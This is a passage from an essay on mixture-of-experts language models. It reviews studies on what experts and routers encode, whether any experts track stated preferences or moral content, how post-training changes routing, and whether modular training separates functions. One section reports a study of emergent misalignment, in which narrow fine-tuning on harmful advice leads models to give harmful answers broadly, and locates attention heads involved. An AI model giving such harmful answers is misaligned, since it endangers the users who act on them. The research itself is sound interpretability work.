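Lasy and colleagues studied what makes a router select an expert and found that it was rarely one thing. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then rebuild the hidden state from the nonzero ones. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something recognizable, such as words for injuries. The autoencoders for OLMoE had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token, and those for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072, with 64 or 128 active.

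Such features are useful for studying routers because router scores are linear, so each feature adds or subtracts a definite amount. In one middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, the features predicted the router's choice of experts with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions from token counts.

For each expert, the researchers estimated how much every feature raised its score relative to the score it had to beat to be selected. They took the 20 features that best predicted the expert's selection, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in 1 cluster. If the features were assigned at random, the expected number of clusters would be

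50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. An expert in another layer of gpt-oss-20b handled words for bruises and other injuries, names of electronic components, the endings of brand names, and punctuation in code and citations. Another expert handled both instructions for C compilers and words for herbs and spices.

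Some features have to share an expert, because gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts per layer and the autoencoder found about 4,000 features for each one. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why unrelated features might end up together. The first is that features active at the same moment can interfere with each other if the same expert processes both, so it is safer to combine features that rarely occur together. Few texts mention both bruises and diodes, for example, so one expert can handle each when it comes up. The second, discussed earlier, is that load balancing over small groups of texts puts unlike things on the same expert.

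Neither explanation fully fits the measurement. If routers mainly grouped unlike features, the average should be above the 16.6 expected by chance, but it is well below. Features that share an expert are more alike than random ones, perhaps because similar hidden states get similar router scores. Interference and load balancing could still limit how strongly similar features cluster, but Lasy and colleagues didn't train models under different conditions to test this.

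A count of 1 is also a very strict standard for having one subject. Injuries, drugs and anatomy could easily fall into three of the 50 clusters, and a medical expert would then seem to have three subjects. The count also gives a rare feature the same weight as a common one, so an expert with one main job and many minor ones would seem to have no main job.

### Why the same labels pass one test and fail another

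Lasy and colleagues also applied Herbst's labeling method to their own two models. They compared it with RouterInterp, their method for turning an expert's 45 most predictive features into one longer description. These are the average F1 scores:

| Description of the expert | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of its most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst's short label | 0.38 | 0.31 |
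| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In OLMoE, the short labels did worse than a plain list of tokens, and 19 percent of them scored zero. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but their test was easier. Half of their passages were positive, so a label that accepted everything would score 0.67. The later test used a stricter judge, and only 15 percent of its passages were positive, so the same label would score 0.26.

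The choice of positive passages also matters. Herbst and colleagues chose passages where an expert had its largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage in which the router selected it. Suppose an expert receives 100 tokens from formulas and 900 from elsewhere, and its output is ten times as large on the formulas. The 20 strongest passages will all contain formulas, so a label about formulas will fit similar passages very well but not most of the tokens the expert receives. A short label can therefore describe an expert's strongest effects correctly and still leave out most of what it does. Judging by their scores, even the longer RouterInterp descriptions leave out a good deal.

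### Neurons spread over mixed experts

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether individual neurons are organized by subject. They scored each neuron by the total size of its contributions to the residual stream on a given kind of text. This score depends on the neuron's activity, its expert's routing weight and the length of the vector the neuron writes. In each layer of six models, they selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each of nine kinds of text, including code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese.

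Two sets of neurons chosen from different documents on the same subject shared 58 to 74 percent of their members, depending on the model. Sets for different subjects shared 15 to 24 percent. Random sets would share about 6 percent, so the subjects have some neurons in common, but each has a fairly stable set of its own.

Vocabulary could explain this, since medical texts contain medical words. As a control, Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement using only tokens that appeared in every kind of text. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, but they made up 9 to 16 percent of the text. In OLMoE, overlap across subjects rose from 24 to 48 percent, so the words account for some of the sharing. But overlap within a subject also rose, from 74 to 86 percent. Across the six models, 74 to 91 percent of the original gap between the two remained. The models therefore use different neurons for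 the same few words in different subjects. Because so few distinct tokens qualified, the control provides little evidence about how the models process content words.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 16 percent of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons specific to a given subject. These experts received 40 percent of the routed selections for that subject and 14 percent of those for other subjects. The router favors them for one subject but still uses them for others, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about whether routing follows subjects.

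Zhou and colleagues also checked whether routing alone could produce the result. If the neurons in an expert always kept the same order of importance, two subjects that used the same expert would select the same neurons from it. Overlap across subjects in Qwen3-30B-A3B could then have reached 29 percent, but they observed 16 percent. So the important neurons differ between subjects even within a single expert, and a routing log can't show this.

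Removing code neurons confirmed that the models need them to program. When the researchers switched off the top 10 percent of neurons for code, all six models scored 0.4 percent or less on two programming tests. Removing a random 10 percent never lowered any score by more than 16 points. But the researchers tested each model only on tasks that matched the removed neurons. They didn't give the models a history or medical test after removing the code neurons, so we can't tell how much of the damage was specific to code.

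"Subject" may also be too simple a label for these sets of neurons. Sets chosen using multiple-choice questions shared, on average, only 35 percent of their neurons with sets chosen using ordinary text on the same subject. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the set chosen using Chinese multiple-choice questions cut the score on a Chinese exam from 84 to 37 percent, while removing the set chosen using ordinary Chinese text cut it only to 77 percent. The exam was multiple-choice, so some neurons in the first set probably help the model answer in that format.

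### Which expert produces a feature?

Herbst's labels are based on an expert's output, but a large output may have little effect on the next word, or later layers may cancel it. Lasy's features are based on the expert's selection. They show why an expert runs, but it could still add almost nothing when it does. Zhou's sets are based on scores for the expert's neurons. These scores show differences inside an expert, but they measure size and leave out direction, so two neurons can score equally while pushing the model toward opposite words.

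*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these approaches by training sparse autoencoders on a layer's output. The output is a weighted sum over experts, so each feature's activation also splits into one part per expert, plus a constant. The arithmetic is the same as for direct logit attribution, with a feature's vector in place of a word's.

The study examined three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features for each. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51 percent of the positive contributions on average, while the largest routing weight averaged 23 percent. An expert counted as dominant if it generally supplied at least a fifth of a feature, and 57 to 62 percent of features had exactly one dominant expert. One expert in layer 30 mainly served Java and Android code, another front-end web code, and another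 geography and weather.

Each expert has thousands of features, even when each feature has one main expert, so this result may be less tidy than it looks beside the mixture of bruises and diodes. The published proportions imply that an average expert in layer 30 dominated about 9,000 features. Zhuo and colleagues found that most experts' features concentrated on a few themes, but they illustrated the themes with word clouds, which make common words large and hide rare ones. Their results and Lasy's are compatible if most experts have a few main themes and many smaller tasks. The two teams also studied different models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts may need to cover less.

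### Changing what a labeled expert does

The strongest test of a job description is to interfere with the expert and see whether the words the description predicts become more or less likely. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes such experiments in a model of about 80 million parameters, the same one that sent "bank" to different experts in river and financial contexts. Each of its experts only computes one number from the hidden state, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream.

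The model uses cosine routing, which places each token and expert in a shared space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. The researchers labeled each expert by the words its output vector favored. One expert favored "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another favored European capitals.

They then moved tokens' positions toward an expert for words about time. Across 44 prompts, this raised the probability of such words by a median of 321 percent. The increase can't all be credited to one expert, because moving a token changes its distance from every expert in the layer. In a cleaner test, blocking one time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34 percent, and blocking one geography expert lowered the probability of place words by 23 percent. Blocking a random expert had no effect. Replacing the geography expert's output vector cut the probability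 of place words by 46 percent and changed nothing on unrelated prompts.

Labels for two other categories, numbers and connecting words such as "moreover", failed the blocking test. Blocking those experts had almost no effect, apparently because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Only about 15 percent of the model's experts had a clearly coherent set of favored words, and about 65 percent were mixed to some degree. Experts in large models can write in many directions, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to label.

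The three answers differ on how many jobs an expert has, but the kind of job is the same in each. When the hidden state contains a certain pattern, the expert adds a vector that makes certain features or words more likely. An expert may do this for one pattern or for thousands of unrelated ones, possibly using different neurons each time. Such a job is much narrower than the caution or helpfulness in the original picture of competing drives, whether or not it could amount to a desire. The LaTeX expert makes a closing brace more likely whether the formula is right or wrong. Steering toward the time expert raised the probability of time words on all but one of the 44 prompts, which included deliberately unsuitable ones such as "The recipe calls for".

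## Do any experts track preferences or values?

Some experts respond to preferences, at least when a user has written them down. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. They trained OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral to follow stated preferences, then looked for the experts involved. An expert that responds to "explain this to a beginner" would be much closer to tracking a value than one that closes braces in LaTeX.

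### Experts for stated preferences

Each training example had a question and a system message, which is an instruction placed before the conversation. The system messages described what groups of users preferred in four areas: style, background knowledge, amount of information and harmlessness. For example, a message might specify formal language and an expert reader. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a response to fit each message.

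Islam and colleagues tuned the models in two stages. In the first, they changed only the routers, so a model could follow preferences better only by sending tokens to different existing experts. In the second, they froze the routers and trained only the experts that the retrained routers selected most often in each layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a measure of word overlap with the reference responses rose from 0.31 to 0.35 after the first stage and to 0.37 after the second, so rerouting produced most of the gain. In Mixtral, training the experts contributed more.

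To find out what had changed inside the models, the team used a crosscoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one list of features and gives each feature two output vectors, one for each model. The team compared the lengths of those vectors, a for the tuned model and b for the untuned one:

score = ½ × ((a − b) ÷ max(a, b) + 1)

A feature counted as specific to the tuned model if it scored at least 0.9, which requires length b to be at most a fifth of length a. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.15, the score is 0.925. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 157 of 65,536 features qualified.

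The team then matched each feature to an expert. They compared how often the router selected each expert on tokens where the feature was active and on the other tokens in the same texts, and chose the expert with the largest difference. One feature responded to words about the reader's knowledge, such as "audience", "familiarity" and "advanced". The router sent 52 percent of the tokens that activated this feature to expert 101 in layer 25, compared with about 6 percent if it had spread tokens evenly across the experts.

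The matches in Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.94 for distinctness and 0.81 for stability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Distinctness is 1 minus the average overlap between the experts matched to different features. Stability is the agreement between matches made from different samples of text.

The distinctness score of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and matching every feature to an expert at random would give 1 − 1/128, or 0.99. A score of 0.94 means that about 6 percent of feature pairs share an expert, as they would if the features were spread evenly over about 17 experts. Stability is better evidence, because random matches would rarely agree from one sample to the next. But Islam and colleagues chose the number of texts and the number of experts per feature by searching for settings that did well on these two scores. They call the stability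 "very high" in their results and "moderate" in their list of limitations.

They also tested whether the matched experts affect what a model writes. In the untuned models, they raised the router's scores for the experts matched to each of the four kinds of preference. For every kind, this brought the models' next-token predictions closer to those of the tuned models than raising the scores of random experts did. The matched experts therefore had a specific effect even before tuning. The size of that effect is harder to judge, because boosting random experts may disrupt a model and so exaggerate the difference.

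### Representing a preference and having one

A waiter who writes "no onions" on an order represents the customer's preference without sharing it. If the next customer wants extra onions, the waiter will write that down just as accurately.

Most of the features in this study seem to record the user's preference. In OLMoE, 85 percent of them were active mainly on the system message, where that preference is stated, as were 82 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mixtral was the exception, with 41 percent active mainly in the response. Even these response features could just help the model carry out the request, because writing formally for a user requires some representation of formality.

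An expert with a preference for formal language should push toward formality even when the message specifies casual language or when there is no message. That would meet the persistence and conflict tests described earlier. Islam and colleagues didn't look for such an expert. Their models learned to write whatever the message specified, so an expert that always pushed toward one style would have raised the loss on every example that specified another.

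The tuning also made preference-related experts more likely to appear. Its first stage trained the routers to sort text in ways that help the model follow preferences, and its second stage trained only the experts that those routers used most. The team then examined one layer per model, chosen because tuning had changed its routing the most. The results show that a mixture model can organize stated preferences by expert when training encourages it, but they don't show how often this happens without such training.

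Unlike the safety rating in ArmoRM, an expert associated with harmlessness also had no separate measure of harmlessness to satisfy.

### Moral content without special tuning

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, looked for experts that specialize in morality in the base version of OLMoE, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. The study used 240 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, on themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. For every expert in every layer, it tested whether a linear classifier could distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones using only that expert's output.

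Of the 1,024 classifiers, 1,020 were right more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the layer with the best results, even the worst expert's classifier reached 84 percent. If a few experts had specialized in morality, only their classifiers should have done well.

Reblitz-Richardson bypassed the router and gave all 64 experts in a layer the same input, the average of the sentence's hidden states. If that average already separates moral sentences from neutral ones, most experts' outputs will too, whatever the experts normally do. The classifiers show that moral information remains in the experts' outputs, but they don't show that OLMoE has 1,020 moral experts or whether the model uses the information.

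The router's average probability for any one expert differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between moral and neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson calls this negligible, but with 64 experts the average probability is only about 1.6 percent, so the largest difference was more than an average expert's share. In one layer, 19 of the 64 experts differed by more than half a percentage point. The routers seem to respond somewhat to moral content, or to the words that express it. These figures come from averaged hidden states, and averaging could hide larger differences on a few important words.

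An expert can respond to moral content without tracking a moral value. An expert that reliably received sentences about cruelty could help the model condemn cruelty, describe it in a novel or translate a news report about it.

### Relying on a passage or on memory

*Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Bai, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of tuning routers first. The goal was to make models answer from the text they are given. Suppose a passage states that the capital of Italy is Milan, and a user asks what the capital is according to the passage. The passage supports "Milan", but what the model learned in training supports "Rome".

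Bai and colleagues trained only the routers, using questions that came with passages. After training, OLMoE gave exactly the expected answer 76.4 percent of the time, up from 28.1 percent, on a test that replaces the correct answers in its passages with different ones. On a simpler test of false statements, the rate rose from 24.1 to 100 percent. Because the experts were unchanged, some of them must already have been able to help the model use a passage.

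The models also kept most of their other abilities. After router tuning on the altered passages, OLMoE's score on the MMLU exam fell only from 50.5 to 48.0, while retraining the whole model lowered it to 32.1. At first sight this looks like a positive result on the reweighting test, since changing the routing altered which source prevailed and did little damage to the model's skill.

But some of the gain probably comes from the format of the answers. OLMoE's exact matches rose even more on SQuAD, from 26.6 to 80.5 percent, though that test's passages aren't altered to contradict anything. The model's score for partial word overlap was already 49.4 before tuning, so it may often have found the right answer but used too many words. In that case, the routers partly learned to keep answers short.

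Bai and colleagues then switched off the experts that the retrained routers selected most. Exact matches on the altered passages fell by 73.2 percent in OLMoE and by 44.2 percent in another mixture model, MiniCPM-MoE. Switching off the same number of experts that the original routers had selected most did less damage. This comparison is biased toward showing a larger effect for the newly selected experts, because the retrained routers relied on them more.

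No fixed group of faithful experts handled every passage. The use of these experts differed enough between sets of questions that the sets formed separate clusters when the team plotted them. Routers trained on one set still improved results on the others, so the patterns must have something in common.

Even if all of the improvement came from greater reliance on the passage, this wouldn't be a choice between goals. The passage and the model's memory are two sources of information, and they would agree if both were accurate. They resemble the brain's planning and habit systems more than the food and safety modules. A system could have a lasting preference for following documents over stating the truth, but these experiments don't show that any expert has one.

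### Harmful and harmless prompts in Mixtral

If there were experts for caution or helpfulness, harmful requests should activate different experts from harmless ones. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compares the two kinds of request in Mixtral, which has 256 experts across 32 layers. For each kind, it ranks the experts by how often the router selected them and counts how many top-ranked experts are needed to cover a given share of the routing.

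| Share of routing covered | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 174 experts | 176 experts |
| 90% | 208 experts | 209 experts |
| 95% | 227 experts | 229 experts |

If the router used all experts equally, covering 80 percent would take 205 of them. Both groups are therefore a little more concentrated than that, and to almost the same degree. The small difference between the groups reversed when Siddiky counted each prompt separately and averaged the results, with harmful prompts needing 154.3 experts and harmless ones 151.1.

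These counts measure how widely the router spreads tokens, not which experts it selects. Two lists of 174 and 176 experts could share as few as 94. Siddiky therefore compared individual experts and found that most had similar shares of the routing in both groups, although a few had a clearly larger share in one. Siddiky also reports that some experts affect refusals more than others.

Each group had only ten prompts, so a few unusual topics or phrasings could easily have produced the differences or hidden larger ones. Mixtral may also be a poor model for finding such differences. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the differences between harmful and harmless prompts are concentrated in fewer experts in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, which have more and smaller experts per layer than Mixtral.

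### What training for conduct changes

Companies teach a model how to behave mostly in post-training, after it has learned to predict ordinary text. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses. The model may then go through preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, or reinforcement learning, or both. If experts carried a model's goals, we might expect these stages to change which experts matter most.

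Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of models saved at different points in training. They ranked the neurons in each layer by the same contribution scores and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how much the ranking changed between consecutive versions. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. With five neurons, swapping two neighbors in the ranking gives a correlation of 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9.

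The median correlation was 0.939 for OLMoE and 0.842 for OpenMoE during pre-training. In post-training it was between 0.997 and 0.998 for OLMoE and Instella, a third open model. But those medians hide a larger change at the start of post-training:

| Step | Model | Neuron rankings | Expert rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between versions in pre-training | OLMoE | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Between versions in pre-training | OpenMoE | 0.842 | 0.916 |
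| Supervised fine-tuning | OLMoE | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instella | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Later post-training | OLMoE and Instella | above 0.997 | above 0.997 |

Training Instella to imitate an assistant reordered its neurons about as much as one of the steps in OpenMoE's pre-training did. The later stages, including preference tuning, changed the order very little. These steps and stages cover different amounts of training, so the numbers don't show how quickly the order changed.

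The rankings also can't show whether a model's goals stayed the same. Because the scores leave out direction, a neuron could begin to promote the opposite words and keep its rank. A change that mattered only in a few difficult conversations would hardly affect the rankings. The results do suggest that preference tuning can change a model's behavior without much changing which neurons and experts contribute most.

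Other kinds of training change routing more. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared routers before and after fine-tuning on mathematics and common-sense questions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning considerably changed the routing probabilities. The paper's own method keeps two experts active for every token, with routing weights that still vary, and discourages the router from using experts that matter less to the task. This method barely changed the routing probabilities but changed the layers' outputs more than ordinary fine-tuning did. It also gave better results, raising OLMoE's average on one group of math tests from 65.2 to 70.2.

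A model can therefore learn new behavior mainly by changing what its experts compute, with little change in how its routers score them. These tests measured ability, though, and training for honesty or caution might affect routing differently.

Reinforcement learning changes individual expert selections often enough to cause practical problems. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after each update of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10 percent of the experts activated for the same response changed, or about 38 of the 384 selections the model makes per token (eight in each of 48 layers).

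The problem arises because training usually makes several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated version of the model. A common method corrects for this by dividing each token's new probability by its old one, but when the experts change, these ratios can jump around and training can fail. Zheng and colleagues use one ratio for the whole response instead:

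ratio = (new probability of the response ÷ old probability of the response)^(1/number of tokens)

Suppose a response has two tokens, and an update multiplies the first token's probability by 1.5 and the second's by 0.7. The separate ratios are far from 1, but the combined ratio is the square root of their product, or about 1.02. Zheng and colleagues report that training is stable with this method. They attribute the stability to the model keeping its general ability to predict language, so the probability of a whole response doesn't fluctuate drastically even when many experts change.

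This turnover would be surprising if each selected expert stood for a goal, because replacing a tenth of a model's goals at every update should change its responses a great deal. It is much easier to explain if the router often chooses between experts that do similar work and have nearly equal scores. A few of the changes could still be important, since Zheng and colleagues didn't examine which experts changed.

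An earlier solution, routing replay, records the experts that the model used when it wrote a response and uses the same ones while training on that response. According to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), this lets developers optimize a mixture model like a dense one. So the model can learn from rewards while its choice of experts for a batch stays fixed, though the updated model may use different experts when it writes the next batch. *PR2* (2026) still treats such changes in routing, which it calls router drift, as a cause of unstable training.

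These findings are compatible with Zhou's stable rankings, because many tokens can move between closely matched experts while each expert's total contribution stays about the same. But Zhou and colleagues also found periods during OLMoE's pre-training when the ranking of neurons changed substantially even though no more than 5 percent of the routing load moved between experts. A routing log can therefore change when behavior hardly does, and it can stay nearly the same while the experts' computation changes.

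### Traits in the residual stream

Researchers have found better candidates for lasting dispositions outside the experts, mostly in dense models. One kind is a persona vector, a direction in the residual stream associated with a trait such as flattery, rudeness or humor. To find one, researchers have a model write responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then average the hidden states for each group at one layer:

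persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden state while the model writes makes the trait stronger.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined when these directions form for malice, flattery, rudeness and humor in OLMo-3-7B, a dense model with public versions from throughout training. Usable vectors first appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training, although humor barely emerged by the end. The directions kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction. Vectors from early pre-training could still strengthen the traits in the finished assistant.

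Post-training reduced the vectors' effects but didn't erase the directions. For malice and flattery, the reduction happened mainly during preference tuning, the kind of training that hardly changed the neuron rankings in OLMoE and Instella. Those are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the possibility that preference tuning changes how strongly a model expresses existing traits without reorganizing the parts that produce them.

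A persona vector seems more persistent than the preference features in Islam's study, because the same direction strengthens a trait across many unrelated questions and long stretches of training. It may still represent a style of writing more than a goal, since a model can write like a malicious character without having malicious goals.

Persona vectors also exist in mixture-of-experts models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B, a dense model, and gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. The two models gave similar results for many traits. Both already showed all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, and adding the vectors for these traits made little difference.

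Zeng and colleagues also added vectors for two traits at once in Qwen3-8B, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs the traits worked together, in some one trait prevailed, and in others both became much weaker. The two traits never both became much weaker when one was already part of the model's normal behavior. Qwen3-8B has no experts or routers, so a model can settle a conflict between traits without them.

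In a mixture-of-experts model, such a direction can affect behavior without changing the routing, because every selected expert receives it. In the toy layer from earlier, the hidden state (1, 2) gives scores of 1.0, −0.3, 2.1 and 0.6. Suppose the persona vector for humor is (0.4, −0.2). Adding it changes the hidden state to (1.4, 1.8) and the scores to 1.0, −0.52, 2.14 and 0.84. The layer still selects experts 3 and 1, but both now receive an input shifted toward humor, though a different vector could change the selection.

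Some component has to write these directions into the residual stream, and experts may be among those that do. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked at another possibility, attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Their paper, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They made three such models from Qwen2.5-3B, a small dense model, using harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

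For each model, they found a direction that separated misaligned responses from acceptable ones and measured how much each of 368 attention heads pushed toward it. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output those heads would have had in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
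|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers didn't become less coherent, so the reduction wasn't simply the result of a broken model. This resembles a positive result on the removal test, because a broad tendency weakened while the model could still write sensible answers. But the final experiment used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The three models also began as the same network, which makes them more likely to change in the same places.

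In a mixture-of-experts model, the attention heads process every token and no router chooses among them, so a disposition that depended on heads like these might not appear in a routing log. But Haseeb and Tahir ranked only attention heads and didn't compare them with the feed-forward networks, which a mixture-of-experts model replaces with experts. After they replaced the top heads, 11 to 23 percent of answers were still misaligned, and feed-forward networks may be responsible for some of those.

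## Does a modular architecture produce separate functions?

Dividing a network into modules does not by itself give the modules separate functions. To argue that experts act as drives, we must first infer separate functions from separate parts, and then separate goals from separate functions. The best evidence on the first inference comes from *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), which compares two language models trained in the same way except for one routing rule.

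Both models have 14 billion parameters and use about 1 billion per token. Each mixture layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, with eight experts active for each token. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens of text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final stage. In the standard model, the router chose each token's experts independently. In the other model, called EMO, the router had to choose experts for all the tokens in a document from a common pool.

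### How the pool rule works

The router computes its usual probabilities for every token in the document. The layer averages them over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages as the pool. It then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and routes each token to experts in the pool.

Suppose a document has three tokens, the layer has four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one.

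| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Token B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Token C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. Tokens A and B keep their first choices. Token C would have gone to expert 3, but with that expert excluded, its probabilities for experts 1 and 2 rise from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.40, so it goes to expert 1.

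The rule relies on the tokens of one document usually sharing a subject, and nobody labels the documents by subject. Different documents can have different pools, but similar documents should tend to get similar pools because similar hidden states get similar router scores. The experts in a pool can then learn from related text.

The size of the pool used in training affected performance. In shorter test runs, a model always trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6 on the MMLU exam when it used 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6 when it used all of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, from eight experts to the full set, which raised the score with all the experts to 38.1.

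The rule also conflicts with load balancing over a few texts at a time, which pushes each text to be spread across all the experts. Training with this balancing was unstable, with spikes in the gradients.

The solution was to balance the load over a much larger set of documents, as Qiu and colleagues had done. This keeps all the experts in use across documents without penalizing any one document for using only the experts in its pool.

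### Keeping only some of the experts

The two models performed about equally when all their experts were available. EMO scored 42.8 on MMLU and the standard model scored 42.4, but EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four other sets of tests.

Wang, Bhagia and Min then checked whether part of each model could work alone. For each subject, such as physics or history, they ran some example questions, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and discarded all but the highest-ranked. These are the approximate losses on the subject exams:

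| Experts kept | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 12.5% | 15 points | 3 points |

Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives 25 percent, so a loss of 15 points from 42.4 would erase most of the standard model's advantage over guessing. The models' written answers also differed. In one school math problem, Harry slept nine hours and James slept two thirds as long, and the models had to work out how much longer Harry slept. With eight experts per layer, EMO correctly answered three hours. The standard model printed "2005" repeatedly with eight experts, and subtracted 2 from 9 with 32 experts.

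Poor choice of experts doesn't seem to explain the standard model's losses. A more elaborate selection method helped somewhat with larger subsets, but the model's scores still fell sharply as the subsets shrank. EMO did well with either method, and a single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to find a usable subset.

EMO's subsets with 32 or eight experts per layer did worse on MMLU's miscellaneous category than models of the same size trained from scratch. This result is expected if abilities are localized, because miscellaneous questions draw on many subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min left the category out of their averages, so the small losses in the table apply only to questions with a definite subject.

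These scores show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject. Full functional modularity would also require the model to keep performing well on other subjects if someone deleted that group, which the scores don't establish. In one preliminary test, the team retrained a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but didn't match the retrained group on its own, so the group's performance still depended on the rest of the model.

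### What the training objective added

The experts in the two models also specialized differently. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by their routing probabilities. The standard model had groups for prepositions, definite articles and proper names, which is broadly consistent with the early studies of word type. EMO had groups for health, US politics, news reporting, and reviews of films and books. Claude Code, an AI tool, labeled the groups for both models.

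They also compared expert use across 24 subject categories in 20 million web documents. On a scale where 1 means two categories use the experts in identical proportions, most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model. In EMO they generally scored below 0.4, especially in later layers.

Part of this difference comes from the training rule, which makes the tokens of one document draw on the same pool of experts. The rule doesn't require two documents about medicine to share a pool, so the grouping across documents is more informative.

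A third model shows how much the timing of the rule matters. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it in the standard way for a trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only during the final 50 billion. These are its MMLU scores beside EMO's:

| Experts kept per layer | Pool rule throughout | Pool rule at the end only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
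| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, the late version lost 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for the standard model. Less than 5 percent of the training was enough to make its abilities considerably easier to separate. All three models have the same arrangement of experts and routers, so the arrangement can't explain the differences. The arrangement makes experts easy to remove, but whether the remaining ones are still useful depends on how the model was trained.

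Developers can also separate subjects by hand. Wang, Bhagia and Min describe two earlier systems, BTX and FlexOlmo, whose developers divided the training data by subject, trained separate experts on each subject, and merged the experts into one mixture. Subsets of such a model can work alone, but Wang, Bhagia and Min object that subject labels are often ambiguous and hard to obtain, and that fixed categories limit the whole model's performance. The experts in these systems specialize because developers chose different data for them, but an expert for medicine and an expert for code both learn to predict text.

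### Why training misses a division that would work

Real text has no agreed list of functions a model should separate, so it is hard to say how far a standard mixture falls short. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) avoided this problem in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* by creating data with a known correct division. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a label identifying the rule to apply. Each rule multiplies the numbers by its own pair of coefficients and adds the results, so one rule might be 2x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − 3x₂. The modular networks had as many modules as rules.

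They compared four designs:

| Design | How it divides the work |
|---|---|
| Single network | No modules |
| Ordinary modular network | Learns the division from the numbers and the rule label |
| Label-only modular network | Learns the division from the rule label alone |
| Perfectly divided network | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, with 2 to 32 rules, several sizes and three types of network. The perfectly divided network did best in most comparisons, and its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular network usually beat the single network, but only slightly.

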